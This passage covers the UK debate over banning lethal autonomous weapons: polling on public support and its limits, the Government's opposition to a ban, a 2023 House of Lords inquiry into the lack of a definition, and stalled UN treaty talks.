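The Committee's citation does not show whether the submission asked for a ban. A later survey in Future Advocacy's *An Intelligent Future?* found 50 percent support for one. The summary by Stop Killer Robots omits the wording of the question, the sample size, how many people opposed a ban and how many were undecided, so the figure is weak evidence of public demand.

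A larger poll gave a similar result. Amnesty International (2019) reported that 54% of people in the UK opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 61% across all 26 countries surveyed. Ipsos carried out the survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which published the results and wanted a ban. People may oppose a weapon without supporting a legal ban on it. More than half of the opponents across the survey were concerned that the weapons would be "unaccountable", which was also one of Moyes's arguments in 2016.

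The Government was not persuaded. In Amnesty International UK's *Killer robots*, the group quoted its objection that a ban would "prejudice legitimate technological advances".

The UK still had no operational definition of an autonomous weapon in 2023, when a House of Lords committee examined AI in weapons. UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, a summary of that inquiry, called this surprising. The Ministry of Defence had replied that a narrow definition could quickly become outdated and might hinder international discussions, but the Lords thought a lasting definition was possible.

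In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control. Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, but the talks require consensus, so a few countries can hold up an agreement. No such treaty was in force in late 2026.
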